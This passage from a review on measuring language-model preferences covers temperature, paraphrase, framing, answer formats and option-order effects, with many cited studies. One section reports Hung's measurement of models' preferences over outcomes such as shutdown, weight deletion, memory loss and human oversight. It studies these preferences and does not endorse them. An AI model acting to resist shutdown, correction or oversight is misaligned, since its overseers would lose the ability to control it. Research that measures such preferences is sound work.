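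Trhlik and colleagues ran their country comparisons on Llama-3.3-70B at temperatures of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and compared the rankings with their original ones at temperature 1. The rankings barely changed. At every temperature, the average rank correlation with the original was at least 0.976, and countries moved by at most 0.54 places out of 15 on average. The largest shift was at temperature 0, where the model gave one answer per pair in each order, so a slight preference could count as much as a strong one.

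This fits the logistic formula. Changing the temperature moves a choice probability towards or away from 50%, but not across it, so the country that wins most of its comparisons will usually still do so. The ranking can therefore stay stable even when sampling noise changes a lot. The researchers also checked whether choices changed when the model answered as part of a task, such as writing a news article or a vlog script. They found significant differences in 22 of 60 comparisons at a temperature of 1, and in 25 to 31 at temperatures from 0.2 to 0.8. They treat these results as essentially the same, and the increase is small, but it is in the direction the formula predicts. Lower temperatures reduce sampling noise, which makes differences between prompts larger and easier to detect.

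*BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-3.5 five online services that could all do the same job and recorded which one it used. The paper's measure of bias is zero when the model spreads its choices evenly across the services and across their positions in the list. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 reduced the measured bias only from about 0.350 to 0.285. The model kept roughly the same favourites and chose them a little less often.

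Sometimes the temperature has almost no visible effect. Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, asked Llama 3.3 70B to rate a person's ability from 1 to 5 based on sentences about everyday tasks that contained the word "even" or "only". At a temperature of 1, the model gave every "only" sentence a 5 in every run, for a total of 2,400 answers. People rated these sentences 4.31 on average. On a subset of sentences, the model's ratings stayed highly stable at temperatures from 0 to 2.

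Brousse and Radpour explain that temperature can only add randomness to the distribution the model already has. If the best answer's logit is 10 higher than that of the only alternative, the alternative's probability is about 0.005% at a temperature of 1 and 0.7% at a temperature of 2. If the difference is 1, the probability is 27% at a temperature of 1 and 38% at 2. A model can therefore look random on one question and fixed on another at the same temperature.

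### Can a temperature make a model's randomness human-like?

Nunes and colleagues looked for the temperature at which each model's answers vary as much as people's. They collected ten responses from each model at each of ten temperatures and compared the standard deviations with those of human ratings in 16 types of case. The best temperature ranged from 0.4 for Claude 3 Opus to 1.8 for GPT-4o, with Gemini Pro at 0.9 and Llama 3.2 90b at 1.0. In a later experiment, it was 0.9 for Qwen 3 and 0.8 for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

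These values are imprecise and don't give a general rule for choosing a temperature. A standard deviation estimated from ten answers is typically off by about a quarter, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance. Even at the tuned temperatures, the models' ratings varied less than people's. On the seven-point scale, the average standard deviation was 1.16 for people, about 0.7 for Llama and Gemini, and below 0.6 for Claude and GPT-4o. Only Claude and GPT-4o differed significantly from people, but some models gave identical ratings in every run for some cases.

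One reason for the poor match is that a single temperature has to fit every question. Suppose people split 70–30 on two questions, and the model scores the majority's answer higher by 1 on the first and by 10 on the second. Matching the human split takes a temperature of about 1.2 on the first question and about 11.8 on the second. At 11.8, the model would split 52–48 on the first question. If most people favour the option the model scores lower, no temperature will produce the human split, because raising the temperature only brings the model closer to 50–50.

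The same problem occurs in word association tasks, where many answers are possible. Rodriguez and colleagues prompted three models 100 times with each of 490 cue words at temperatures of 0.3, 1, 1.5 and 2, and compared their first associations with those of about 100 people per word. In response to "beach", people gave 30 different answers, and 47% of them said "sand". At a temperature of 1, Qwen-2.5-32B said "sand" every time.

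The researchers measured how varied the answers were and how typical they were of people's answers. A model scores higher on typicality when it more often gives answers that are popular among people.

| Respondent | Temperature | Different answers per word | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 38.4 | 1.67 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 14.5 | 1.50 |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 33.8 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 6.8 | 1.81 |
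| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 27.5 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 1 | 1.4 | 2.56 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 2 | 2.6 | 2.47 |

At a temperature of 2, Mistral comes close to people in variety, but only by giving many answers that few people would give. Qwen gives popular answers but almost no variety at any temperature tested. No model matched people on both measures. A high enough temperature could probably make Mistral and Llama give as many different answers as people do, but the answers themselves would be less human-like.

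Even if the model's answers matched these human data perfectly, that wouldn't show that its randomness resembles one person's. Brousse and Radpour point out that repeated runs of a model vary around a single judgment, while answers from different people also reflect real differences in how they interpret a sentence. To compare a model's sampling noise with one person's inconsistency, researchers would need to ask that person the same question on several occasions.

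## How large is each part in practice?

In most of the studies that measured both parts, changing the prompt altered more answers than rerunning the same prompt did. The size of the difference depends on what the researchers changed. Some replaced a few words, some changed the tone or restated a chance of success as the matching chance of failure, and one study used a different method of asking altogether.

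### Paraphrases

The most direct comparison uses questions with right answers. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 402 questions from SimpleQA (short factual questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and GSM8K (school maths). Each question had seven equivalent wordings, and each model answered every wording five times at a temperature of 0.7, so sampling noise and prompt sensitivity were measured in the same setting. One language model wrote the paraphrases and two others checked that they kept the meaning. Human annotators agreed with these checks on 97–98% of the pairs they reviewed.

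In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, two answers to the same question were more likely to differ in correctness when the question was worded differently than when the wording was the same. The exception was Llama-3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where the model got only about 1% of the questions right, so correctness hardly varied. On TruthfulQA, two answers from Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time with the same wording and 17.2% of the time with different wordings. Halving these rates gives variances of 0.033 for sampling noise and 0.086 in total, so wording accounts for the remaining 0.053, or 62% of the total.

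Faghih and colleagues also ran the comparison with greedy decoding. Answers to the same wording still differed in correctness in 0.2–4.9% of cases, because servers carry out the calculation slightly differently, while answers to different wordings differed in up to 16.4%.

These rates probably understate both parts, since a model that gives two different wrong answers counts as consistent. They may also be a poor guide to preferences. Knowing a fact makes a model more likely to give the same answer however the question is worded, but no such fact keeps its answers consistent when it is asked which policy it prefers.

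For preferences, Trhlik and colleagues repeated their whole comparison of countries on Llama-3.3-70B with reworded instructions, collecting 63,000 answers for each wording. Paraphrasing changed the results far less than asking for the choice inside a news article, a Reddit post or a school essay. This is evidence that small changes of wording matter less than changes of task, but it doesn't show how either compares with sampling noise.

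*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) divides the variance of the outputs among the prompt, the choice of model and sampling, and finds that sampling accounts for 10–34%. A study that ran each prompt only once would attribute that share to the prompts or the models.

### Tone and persona

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models ten survey questions that social scientists use to place countries on a map of cultural values. One asks whether most people can be trusted, and another asks how justifiable abortion is on a scale from 1 to 10.

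The researchers estimated sampling noise by running one system prompt (the instructions that come before the user's question) with ten random seeds. They estimated prompt variation by using 30 system prompts, which combined three tones with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen". The survey questions stayed the same.

The paper's noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question is the standard deviation of the answers across seeds plus the standard deviation across system prompts, divided by the standard deviation of the models' average answers. The combined noise was larger than the spread between models (a ratio above 1) in 49 of 117 cases, and the median ratio was 0.87. Three further cases had no ratio because a model refused to answer. For instance, Llama 3.1-8B declined the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 system prompts.

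If the two parts are independent, their variances add, so adding their standard deviations overstates the noise. Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge this and chose the sum to be strict. This choice can change which side of the threshold a case falls on. On the happiness question, Qwen2.5-7B had a standard deviation of 0.48 across seeds and 0.26 across system prompts, compared with 0.59 between models. The published ratio is 1.26, but adding the variances instead gives 0.93.

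The study can't show which part is larger, because the researchers measured the two at different temperatures. For the open models, they varied the seed at a temperature of 1 and the system prompt at a temperature of 0. Nguyen and Ahmad's full results list both standard deviations, which can be compared for eight of the nine open models. The answers varied more across seeds in 43 of 79 cases, varied more across system prompts in 16, and didn't vary across either in the other 20.

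Greedy decoding can hide or exaggerate the effect of a prompt, so this result may not be a true reversal of the one for paraphrased test questions. Qwen2.5-3B's ratings of the importance of God had a standard deviation of 0.97 across seeds and zero across the 30 system prompts, but the probabilities behind those identical ratings may still have shifted across prompts. A fair comparison would run each system prompt several times at a temperature of 1.

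The paper is inconsistent about the temperature used for the commercial models. One passage says these models ran at their default settings throughout, but the definition of the wording measure specifies a temperature of 0 for every model. If they ran at their defaults, the spread across system prompts already includes sampling noise, and the ratio counts that noise twice.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a standard deviation of exactly zero across seeds on all ten questions because of how it was tested. Anthropic's interface has no seed setting, so the researchers ran the ten repeats at deterministic settings, which amounts to doing the same calculation ten times. They say the zero is only a lower bound. They could have measured the noise without a seed by running the prompt ten times at a temperature of 1, since a seed is only needed to reproduce a particular random draw.

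In the study's most striking example of prompt variation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was asked how justifiable homosexuality is, and its rating differed from its reference answer under 25 of the other 29 system prompts. The reference is the answer under one system prompt, so the count depends heavily on whether that answer was typical. The count would still be 25 if those 25 ratings were all identical, even though most of the 30 answers would then agree. The standard deviation across all 30 answers, 1.23 points on the ten-point scale, is a better measure of how much they varied.

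Some of the variation may also be a correct response to the prompt. A model told "You are an average human being" could reasonably estimate world opinion, and so rate homosexuality differently than when told "You are an individual." The three tones are easier to treat as equivalent, but changing the tone still had a large effect on some models. It moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units on the cultural map, which is comparable to the distance between countries, and Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11.

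Paraphrasing one question changed its measured noise. In an earlier version of the study, the researchers asked about "the role of God" because one model, AceGPT-7B, had refused to answer the survey's wording. That question had the highest median ratio of the ten questions, at 1.45. When the researchers went back to asking how important God is, the median fell to 0.95 and the question about abortion became the least reliable.

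### Gains and losses

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested how often models change their advice when the same probability is framed as a gain or a loss. They wrote 240 scenarios in which someone asks for advice on a serious decision, such as putting savings into a friend's startup. For example, the gain version gives a 60% chance that the investment will lead to a positive outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it won't. The models could answer yes, no or uncertain. Across seven models and four probability levels, the answer differed between the two versions 32.4% of the time.

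To compare this with repetition, the researchers ran each version three times on three of the models, using 32 scenarios rewritten in a conversational style. Two answers to the same version disagreed 7.12% of the time, while answers to the gain and loss versions disagreed with each other 34.32% of the time. If each user chose a version at random, two users' answers would disagree 20.7% of the time, and framing would account for about two thirds of that disagreement.

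All of these runs used temperature 0. The 7.12% is therefore not sampling noise in the strict sense, and repeated runs at temperature 1 would probably differ more often. The effect of framing might also change at that temperature, so the gap between the two figures applies only to greedy decoding.

The conversational rewrites were a check on whether the framing effect depended on the original template. It didn't appear to. Framing changed 36.8% of answers with the template and 34.2% with the rewrites, a difference small enough to be chance. This doesn't show that rewording leaves answers unchanged, because the paper doesn't report how often a model changed its answer when the wording changed and the frame stayed the same. A model could switch from yes to uncertain in a third of the scenarios because of the rewrite alone and still respond to framing as often as it did with the template.

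The changes had a consistent direction, which is hard to explain as noise. Of the 2,153 changes in the main test, 1,301 went from "uncertain" in the gain version to "no" in the loss version, and 681 went from "yes" to "uncertain". Only 0.63% of all comparisons switched directly between "yes" and "no". Since 98.1% of the changes involved "uncertain", a forced choice between "yes" and "no" could have produced a much smaller effect.

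Zhang and colleagues also tried two remedies. Stating both probabilities in one sentence cut the rate of changed answers from 34.2% to 6.7%. But in the paper's example, this makes the gain and loss versions identical, so the 6.7% is a second estimate of how often repeated runs of the same prompt disagree. A developer can therefore remove the problem by rewriting the user's question, but the models may be as sensitive to framing as before. The other remedy kept the two versions distinct and told the model to base its advice on the underlying probabilities, and answers still changed 22.8% of the time.

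### Answer formats

*Randomness, Not Representation* compares the effect of prompt changes on models with the differences between people's answers in different countries. It uses 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered, with all answers put on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard deviation between countries was 0.114, and reversing the answer scale or changing the type of answer often shifted a model's answers by more than that. The researchers ran each query three times at a temperature of 0 and averaged the results, so the study doesn't give a separate figure for sampling noise.

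They found similar effects when models rated pairs of job application letters written to express contrasting cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Changing the number of points on the rating scale significantly shifted the ratings on five of six cultural dimensions, and asking for reasons before the rating did so on three.

Another experiment tested the forced choices that Mazeika and colleagues used to compare how models value lives in different countries. GPT-4o rated its preference between pairs of countries at a temperature of 1. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale. The answer format can therefore determine whether there is any variation to split into sampling noise and order effects. The five-point scale would have shown neither, while the four-point scale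 might have shown both.

### Whole methods of asking

Hung kept the wording of each prompt fixed and varied the instrument, meaning the kind of task used to measure a preference. The study covers 15 outcomes that might matter to a model's welfare, such as shutdown or losing its memory between conversations. Hung tested eight models on every outcome with five instruments, five times each, at a temperature of 1.

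There were five instruments. The first forced the model to choose between two outcomes, and the second asked it to predict its own choice. The third and fourth offered the model points for accepting an outcome and looked for the intensity at which it stopped accepting. The third gave the intensity in numbers and the fourth in words. The fifth asked the model for the rate at which it would trade one outcome for another.

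The main analysis covers only five of the eight models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The other three were excluded because the method needs a score for every combination. Claude Opus 4.8 gave an exchange rate of exactly zero in every usable answer, so it had no ranking of outcomes on that instrument. Hermes, a model built on Llama, hit the length limit in 32.4% of its responses. Hung also dropped Llama 3.1-70B for missing scores.

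| Source of variance | Share | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats | 31.1% | The score when the same measurement runs again |
| Instrument by outcome | 29.7% | How high an outcome scores on one instrument rather than another, for all models alike |
| Model by instrument by outcome | 18.6% | How a particular model ranks the outcomes on different instruments |
| Outcome | 17.9% | How high an outcome scores across all models and instruments |
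| Model by outcome | 2.7% | A model's own ranking, whichever instrument is used |

The two rows that involve the instrument add up to 48.3%, compared with 31.1% for repeats. But each repeat's score combines several answers, which averages out some of the sampling noise, so single answers would vary more. Hung also put the scores for each model and instrument on a common scale before the analysis. This removed any general difference between models or between instruments, so the shares describe only the variation that remained.

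For claims about one model in particular, the 18.6% and 2.7% rows matter. Together they cover all the differences between models' rankings, and 87.6% of that variation changes with the instrument. To check how much of this could be an accident of the method, Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which each model had one fixed ranking and the instruments had no effect. The method still attributed 27.8% of the variation to the instrument on average, and 44.2% at most, both far below the real figure. The real figure also stayed between 77.7% and 93.4% when Hung removed any one instrument, any one model, or four outcomes that fitted one of the instruments poorly.

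The same variances predict how reliable other designs would be, using the method of generalizability theory. With $n_i$ instruments and $n_r$ repeats, the reliability of a model's ranking is

$$G = \frac{0.0279}{0.0279 + \dfrac{0.1963}{n_i} + \dfrac{0.3279}{n_i n_r}}$$

where 0.0279 is the variance of the models' own rankings, 0.1963 is the part that depends on the instrument, and 0.3279 is the variance between repeats. Five instruments and five repeats give 0.348. Doubling the repeats raises this only to 0.378, because it shrinks just the last term. Doubling the instruments shrinks both of the last two terms and gives 0.516. Even with unlimited repeats, five instruments could not take the figure above 0.415. Reaching 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 instruments with five repeats each.

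This projection assumes that new instruments would differ from one another about as much as the existing five do, but some pairs of those five agree much more closely than others. Averaged over models, the forced choice and the self-prediction ranked the outcomes almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, and the two points tasks correlated at 0.86. The forced choice's correlations with the two points tasks were only 0.01 and −0.29. Adding more versions of the forced choice would therefore help much less than the formula predicts.

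The low correlations also show that these instruments are far from being paraphrases of each other. A model might, without contradiction, prefer one outcome to another and still be unwilling to give up any points for it. Hung planned to vary the wording as well but used only one version of each prompt, so the study doesn't estimate ordinary prompt variation.

Reliability also varied greatly between outcomes. For human oversight it was 0.894, so a different set of instruments would probably rank the five models in much the same order. For four other outcomes, including the deletion of a model's weights and the loss of its memory, the estimate was zero, which means the instruments couldn't reliably tell one model from another. The models may still have cared about these outcomes.

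### Why the figures don't fit on one scale

| Study | What ran again | What changed in the prompt | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faghih and colleagues | Same wording, temperature 0.7 | Paraphrase | Chance that two answers differ in correctness |
| Nguyen and Ahmad | One system prompt, temperature 1 for open models | Tone and persona, temperature 0 for open models | Standard deviation relative to the spread between models |
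| Zhang and colleagues | Same frame, temperature 0 | Gain or loss | Chance that two recommendations differ |
| *Randomness, Not Representation* | No separate measure | Scale direction and type of answer | Shift on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Hung | A whole score, temperature 1 | Instrument | Share of variance in standardised scores |

The shares of variation calculated above for framing (66%) and paraphrasing (62%) are not directly comparable. The framing figure comes from three models' advice at a temperature of 0, while the paraphrasing figure comes from one model's right and wrong answers at a temperature of 0.7. Raising the temperature in the framing study would probably lower its figure, because repeats would disagree more often.

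The same data can also give different shares depending on the units. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers about happiness, the seeds contribute 65% of the total if we add standard deviations and 77% if we add variances. Nguyen and Ahmad's ratio depends on which other models are in the study, too. Adding one model with extreme answers would widen the spread between models and lower the other models' ratios, even though their answers would be no steadier. On the homosexuality question, the median ratio is low partly because three models gave the maximum rating of 10 every time.

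Studies of prompt sensitivity also measure different things. GPT-4o-mini was one of the two steadiest models in Nguyen and Ahmad's study, with a median ratio of zero. In the framing study it was the least steady of the seven models, changing its advice 63.3% of the time. The two studies changed different things and asked for different kinds of answer, and we can't tell which difference matters more. But a model's result on one kind of prompt change clearly doesn't reliably predict its result on another.

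### Do more capable models vary less?

On questions with right answers, better models are generally less sensitive to wording. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), an earlier study by Faghih's group, reports mismatch rates on paraphrased GSM8K problems of 17.7% for Qwen-3 0.6B, a very small model, 12.7% for GPT-3.5 and 3.1% for GPT-4.1. Part of this decline is unavoidable, since a model that gets nearly every problem right will rarely change its answer. In the later study, however, the share of GSM8K problems solved under every wording grew faster than accuracy in all ten comparisons between a smaller and a larger model.

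When Faghih and colleagues turned on the reasoning mode of six Qwen3 models, the models became more consistent across wordings on GSM8K but less consistent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Average accuracy on MMLU fell by 3.0 percentage points, while the share of questions that the models answered correctly under every wording fell by 10.9 points.

Newer models are also less affected by untidy text. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had four models judge which of two people a passage supported, if either, with and without typing errors, informal spelling and missing punctuation in the passage. At a realistic level of these errors, Llama-3.1-8B from 2024 changed 12.3% of its judgments and Qwen3-8B from 2025 changed 6.3%. Two models from 2026, GPT-5.4 and Gemma-4-12B, changed 2.1% and 1.8%. Gemma-4-12B is much smaller than GPT-5.4, so size alone evidently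 doesn't explain the improvement.

Evidence about opinions and preferences is thinner and less consistent. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Ceron and colleagues in which rewording political statements affected larger models less than smaller ones, though it still affected them. In Nguyen and Ahmad's study, the median noise-to-signal ratio for the Qwen2.5 family was 1.54 for the smallest model, zero for the middle one and 0.25 for the largest. GPT-4o's ratio was 1.14, compared with zero for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The framing study shows no clear trend either, as GPT-5 changed its advice 33.4% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4.1-mini at 29.2%.

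*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) appears to offer evidence in the other direction. It splits a model's error into bias, the model's consistent tendency towards a wrong answer, and variance, its inconsistency between runs. It defines *error-incoherence* as variance divided by total error. As Qwen3 models grew larger, their error-incoherence on MMLU fell for easy questions but tended to rise for hard ones.

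The researchers collected at least 30 answers to most questions, each with a different random seed. On the coding and safety tasks, only the seed changed, so this variance is sampling noise. On MMLU and on GPQA, a test of scientific reasoning, each run also had a different random set of worked examples before the question. The variance on those two tests therefore mixes sampling noise with one kind of prompt variation, and the published measure doesn't separate them.

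Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when the model's answers vary less. Suppose a small model has a total error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance, and a larger one has a total error of 0.15, of which 0.06 is variance. Error-incoherence is 25% for the small model and 40% for the larger one, although the larger one has less variance. Hägele and colleagues found a similar pattern on the hard questions, where bias fell faster than variance as models got larger. Error-incoherence also requires a correct answer to define bias, and a preference between two policies doesn't have one.

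Their results on reasoning are more relevant to sampling noise in preferences. The researchers compared runs of the same question and found more error-incoherence when the model reasoned or acted for longer than usual. They also asked the models open-ended safety questions, which had no correct answer, and converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The answers varied more on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, responded differently in nearly every run to a question about being disconnected. Different responses can still express the same choice, so this variation doesn't measure how often the model would have changed its answer in a forced choice.

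## Does an option order effect show bias, indifference or an unstable preference?

Many prompt changes could give a model a reason to answer differently, but swapping the order of two outcomes doesn't, unless the model takes the list to be a ranking. Researchers can measure the order effect and cancel it out, because a pair has only two orders and order tends to shift a given model's answers in the same direction on many questions. Interpreting the effect is harder. A model that picks Option A whichever outcome is listed there may have a habit of answering "A", may be indifferent between the outcomes, or may have no settled preference between them.

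### A preference and an order pull

Suppose the model values the poverty outcome above the carbon tax by a utility gap $g$, and the option listed first gains an order pull $b$. If $p$ is the choice probability of the poverty outcome at a temperature of 1, its log-odds are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = g \pm b$$

with a plus sign when the poverty outcome comes first and a minus sign when it comes second. With a pull of 2, the model gives these choice probabilities:

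| Utility gap | Poverty first | Poverty second | Average | With no pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.2 | 0.900 | 0.142 | 0.521 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 0.953 | 0.269 | 0.611 | 0.731 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.881 | 0.939 | 0.982 |

The same pull reverses a weak preference but not a strong one. With greedy decoding, the choice depends on the order whenever the pull is larger than the gap. The order-sensitive model from the earlier sections, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, has a gap of zero and a pull of 2.2.

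The gap is the average of the two log-odds, and the pull is half the difference between them. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) used this method on 12 models that chose between investment portfolios with different returns and risks. They also offered each model two identical portfolios, so that only the pull could affect its choice. Nine of the 12 models gave one label more than 95% of the probability on average, which corresponds to a pull of about 3 or more, compared with 2 in the table.

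All 12 models still favoured a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk in every comparison. Buchanan and Foster had already removed the pull from these results, so they show a sensible underlying preference, but not that the models picked the better portfolio in both orders.

Training can also change a model's pull towards a position or label without changing its preference. Buchanan and Foster trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B to have the same nearly risk-neutral attitude, and penalised one of them for favouring a position. Both versions learned the intended attitude to risk. When the portfolios were identical, the version trained without the penalty gave its favoured label about 70% of the probability, while the version trained with it split the probability almost evenly. The two training runs also differed in other ways, but the result is consistent with a response habit that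 is separate from the preference.

### How often answers flip, and which way

A preference gap between two options and a pull toward one position can fit any two choice probabilities, one for each option order, so a single pair of options can't test this statistical model. A test needs to check whether the same pull explains a language model's answers to many questions.

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) splits the order effect into two measures. The *flip rate* is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes with the order. The *positional skew* is how unevenly the answers to those questions fall across the positions. When every option appears equally often in every position, multiplying the two gives a common measure of bias, the standard deviation of the share of all answers that each position receives.

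With two options the reason is easy to see. A model that sticks with the poverty outcome answers "A" in one order and "B" in the other. A model whose choice flips answers "A" twice or "B" twice. Only flips can therefore make the totals uneven. If a share $F$ of the pairs flip, and a share $s$ of those always go to "A", then

$$\text{share of "A" answers} = \frac{1}{2} + F\left(s - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

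Swapping the option order might change one model's choice on 40% of pairs, and the model might pick "A" in both orders on three quarters of those pairs. Another model's choice might change on only 20% of pairs, with the model picking "A" in both orders every time. Both models answer "A" 60% of the time, although order decides twice as many of the first model's choices.

Ok and colleagues measured both factors for 41 versions of open models on 12 multiple-choice tests. They took the most probable letter as the answer, so there was no sampling noise. Flips were more common when the top two options were close, as the log-odds model predicts. In a typical case, if we randomly paired a question that flipped with one that didn't, the top two options would be closer on the one that flipped about 85% of the time. The skew followed each model's general leaning towards particular letters.

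They then estimated that leaning and removed it from the probabilities. If one fixed leaning per model caused all the flips, removing it should have made the answers agree across orders. On tests with at least three options, the skew fell by about a third, but the flip rate barely changed. Errors in the estimated leaning may account for some of the remaining flips. Any flips those errors don't explain must come from order affecting different questions in different ways, in which case a fixed leaning towards "A" explains only part of the effect.

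The same two measures are useful for preferences because they don't require right answers. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, Yazan (2026) asked four models which of two qualities, such as honesty and pride, a future update should improve. Yazan presented each of 496 pairs in both orders under eight versions of the question. The last column below is calculated from the other two, assuming that position bias is the difference between the two positions' shares of the answers.

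| Model | Pairs that flip | Position bias | Flips that go to the favoured position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 18.8% | 0.07 | 69% |
| Gemma4-31B | 19.8% | 0.11 | 78% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43.8% | 0.36 | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46.2% | 0.45 | 99% |

Almost all of Claude Sonnet 5's flips go the same way, as they would if option order were influencing its answers. GPT-5.6-Terra's flips are more mixed. Each version of the question was run only once per order, so some flips may be sampling noise. A model that answered by tossing a coin would, on average, flip on half of the pairs, with equal numbers going each way.

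Option A always comes first in these studies, so they don't show whether the pull comes from the position or the letter. A researcher can separate the two by sometimes listing Option B first. Suppose the pull of 2 consists of 1.5 for coming first and 0.5 for the letter A. With a gap of 0.2, the model picks the poverty outcome 90% of the time when it is first and labelled A, but 77% when it is first and labelled B.

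Crow Tech's *Arbitrary Choices Are Not Random*, a 2026 study by Daniel Alonso, used no letter labels and asked 42 models to choose between words, such as "sweet or bitter?" Averaged over both orders, the models picked the first word 67.5% of the time, so position alone can affect the choice. The direction of this effect depends on the model. Liquid AI's LFM2-24B-A2B picked the first word 82.4% of the time and showed almost no preference between the words themselves. GPT-5.4 picked the second word 65.2% of the time.

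### What averaging both orders recovers

*Counterbalancing* means presenting each pair equally often in both orders, and researchers also use it in experiments on people. If the pull is the same in both orders, the average choice probability always falls on the correct side of 50%, so it shows which option the model prefers, but it understates how strong the preference is. In the first table, a gap of 1 gives an average of 61%, compared with 73% for a model with no pull. Averaging the log-odds would recover the gap exactly, but most researchers average the choices.

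Averaging the results from both orders also removes the evidence of an order effect. The average includes both orders, so it is the same whichever comes first. That consistency follows from the arithmetic and is not evidence about the model. When the two orders gave conflicting answers, Yazan scored the pair as a tie, with half a win for each quality. Such a tie could mean that the model is indifferent, or that it has a real preference weaker than the effect of option order.

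Pooling can make answers look neutral in the same way. In Crow Tech's study, the answers to "triangle or oval?" split exactly 50–50 over 808 runs. Alonso takes this as a sign that neutral answers are possible, but the split would also be 50–50 if all 42 models always picked the first word.

With more than two options, averaging across option orders can make a model choose the same wrong answer consistently. Ok and colleagues multiplied each option's probability in one order by its probability in the reversed order and took the option with the largest product. Accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points, but the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points. In about nine out of ten of these new cases, the wrong answer had already been the model's most frequent choice. A preference study has no answer key, so researchers would not notice if averaging had produced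 a consistent choice the model had little reason to make.

### Does always picking "A" express indifference?

Mazeika and colleagues argue that when models are forced to choose, they express indifference by always picking A or always picking B. If so, an order effect is compatible with coherent preferences, and averaging over both orders correctly gives a 50–50 split.

Part of their evidence is that order effects appear in low-confidence choices and mostly point the same way for a given model. In five such pairs for each model, GPT-4o often favoured "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". But they call a choice low-confidence when the model doesn't reliably pick one outcome across both orders, so a strong order effect makes a choice low-confidence by definition, whatever causes it.

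They also found that their utility model predicted new choices better after they averaged the two orders. This is good evidence that the order effect isn't part of the preference. But it doesn't show that the language models were indifferent, because averaging would also improve the predictions if they had weak preferences and an unrelated habit of answering "A".

Their best evidence is a series of choices between money and a car. GPT-4o picked the car in both orders when the money was $1,000, and the money in both orders when it was $10,000. At $3,000, it picked "A" in both orders. GPT-4o clearly responds to the amount, so it has preferences even though order decides one of the choices. But the log-odds model implies only that its preference between the options at $3,000 is weaker than its pull toward "A". It might be exactly indifferent, or it might moderately prefer the car.

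A model can choose the same position every time even when its probabilities, averaged over different option orders, favour a particular answer. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, compressed a small Qwen model by storing its weights less precisely. Asked what would be most useful at home during a power failure, the model chose position A in each of four orders that together put every option in every position once. Averaged over those orders, its probability for flashlights and batteries was 0.38, compared with 0.24 for the runner-up. The researchers selected this question to illustrate the pattern, but averaging also raised the compressed model's accuracy on 1,200 questions from 35.1% to 47.8%, so its position bias had been hiding a good deal of knowledge.

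Open models allow a more direct test of the indifference strategy, because researchers can read the log-odds. If a model uses "A" to express indifference, the pull toward "A" should disappear when the gap between the options is large. With a gap of 4, the poverty outcome would have a probability of 0.982 in both orders. If the model simply had a habit of choosing "A", the probability would be 0.998 when the poverty outcome is labelled "A" and 0.881 when it is labelled "B". Greedy decoding would hide this difference, because the model would choose the poverty outcome every time.

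### Allowing a tie

A simpler test is to let the model decline to choose. If it picks "A" only because it has to pick something, it should take a neutral answer when one is available. In the clearest case, GPT-4o answered "No preference" for every pair of countries, and *Randomness, Not Representation* concludes from this that the model values lives equally regardless of nationality. This fits the indifference reading, although the model may also have learned in training that neutrality is the proper answer to questions about nationality.

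"No preference" can also mean either that the outcomes are equally good or that the model has no way to compare them. A researcher can offer these as separate answers, as *Mind the Gap* did with "Equal Preference" and "Depends / Cannot Decide".

But models may not use such answers reliably. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a list of someone else's preferences that left some comparisons open, then asked which option that person preferred. When nothing in the list connected the two options, the models almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet sometimes acknowledged that the options were unconnected and then picked one anyway. A model may therefore be undecided about its own preferences even if it rarely says so.

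A third option can also be attractive for its own sake. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked people and language models which of two patients should receive a scarce treatment when one patient's behaviour, such as heavy drinking, might have contributed to the illness. Respondents could also choose to decide randomly. Most people favoured the less culpable patient, but the models mostly chose to decide randomly, and their answers described allocating treatment by behaviour as unfair. Their choice of the random option therefore expressed a view about fairness rather than indifference about who gets the treatment.

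### Improving one option slightly

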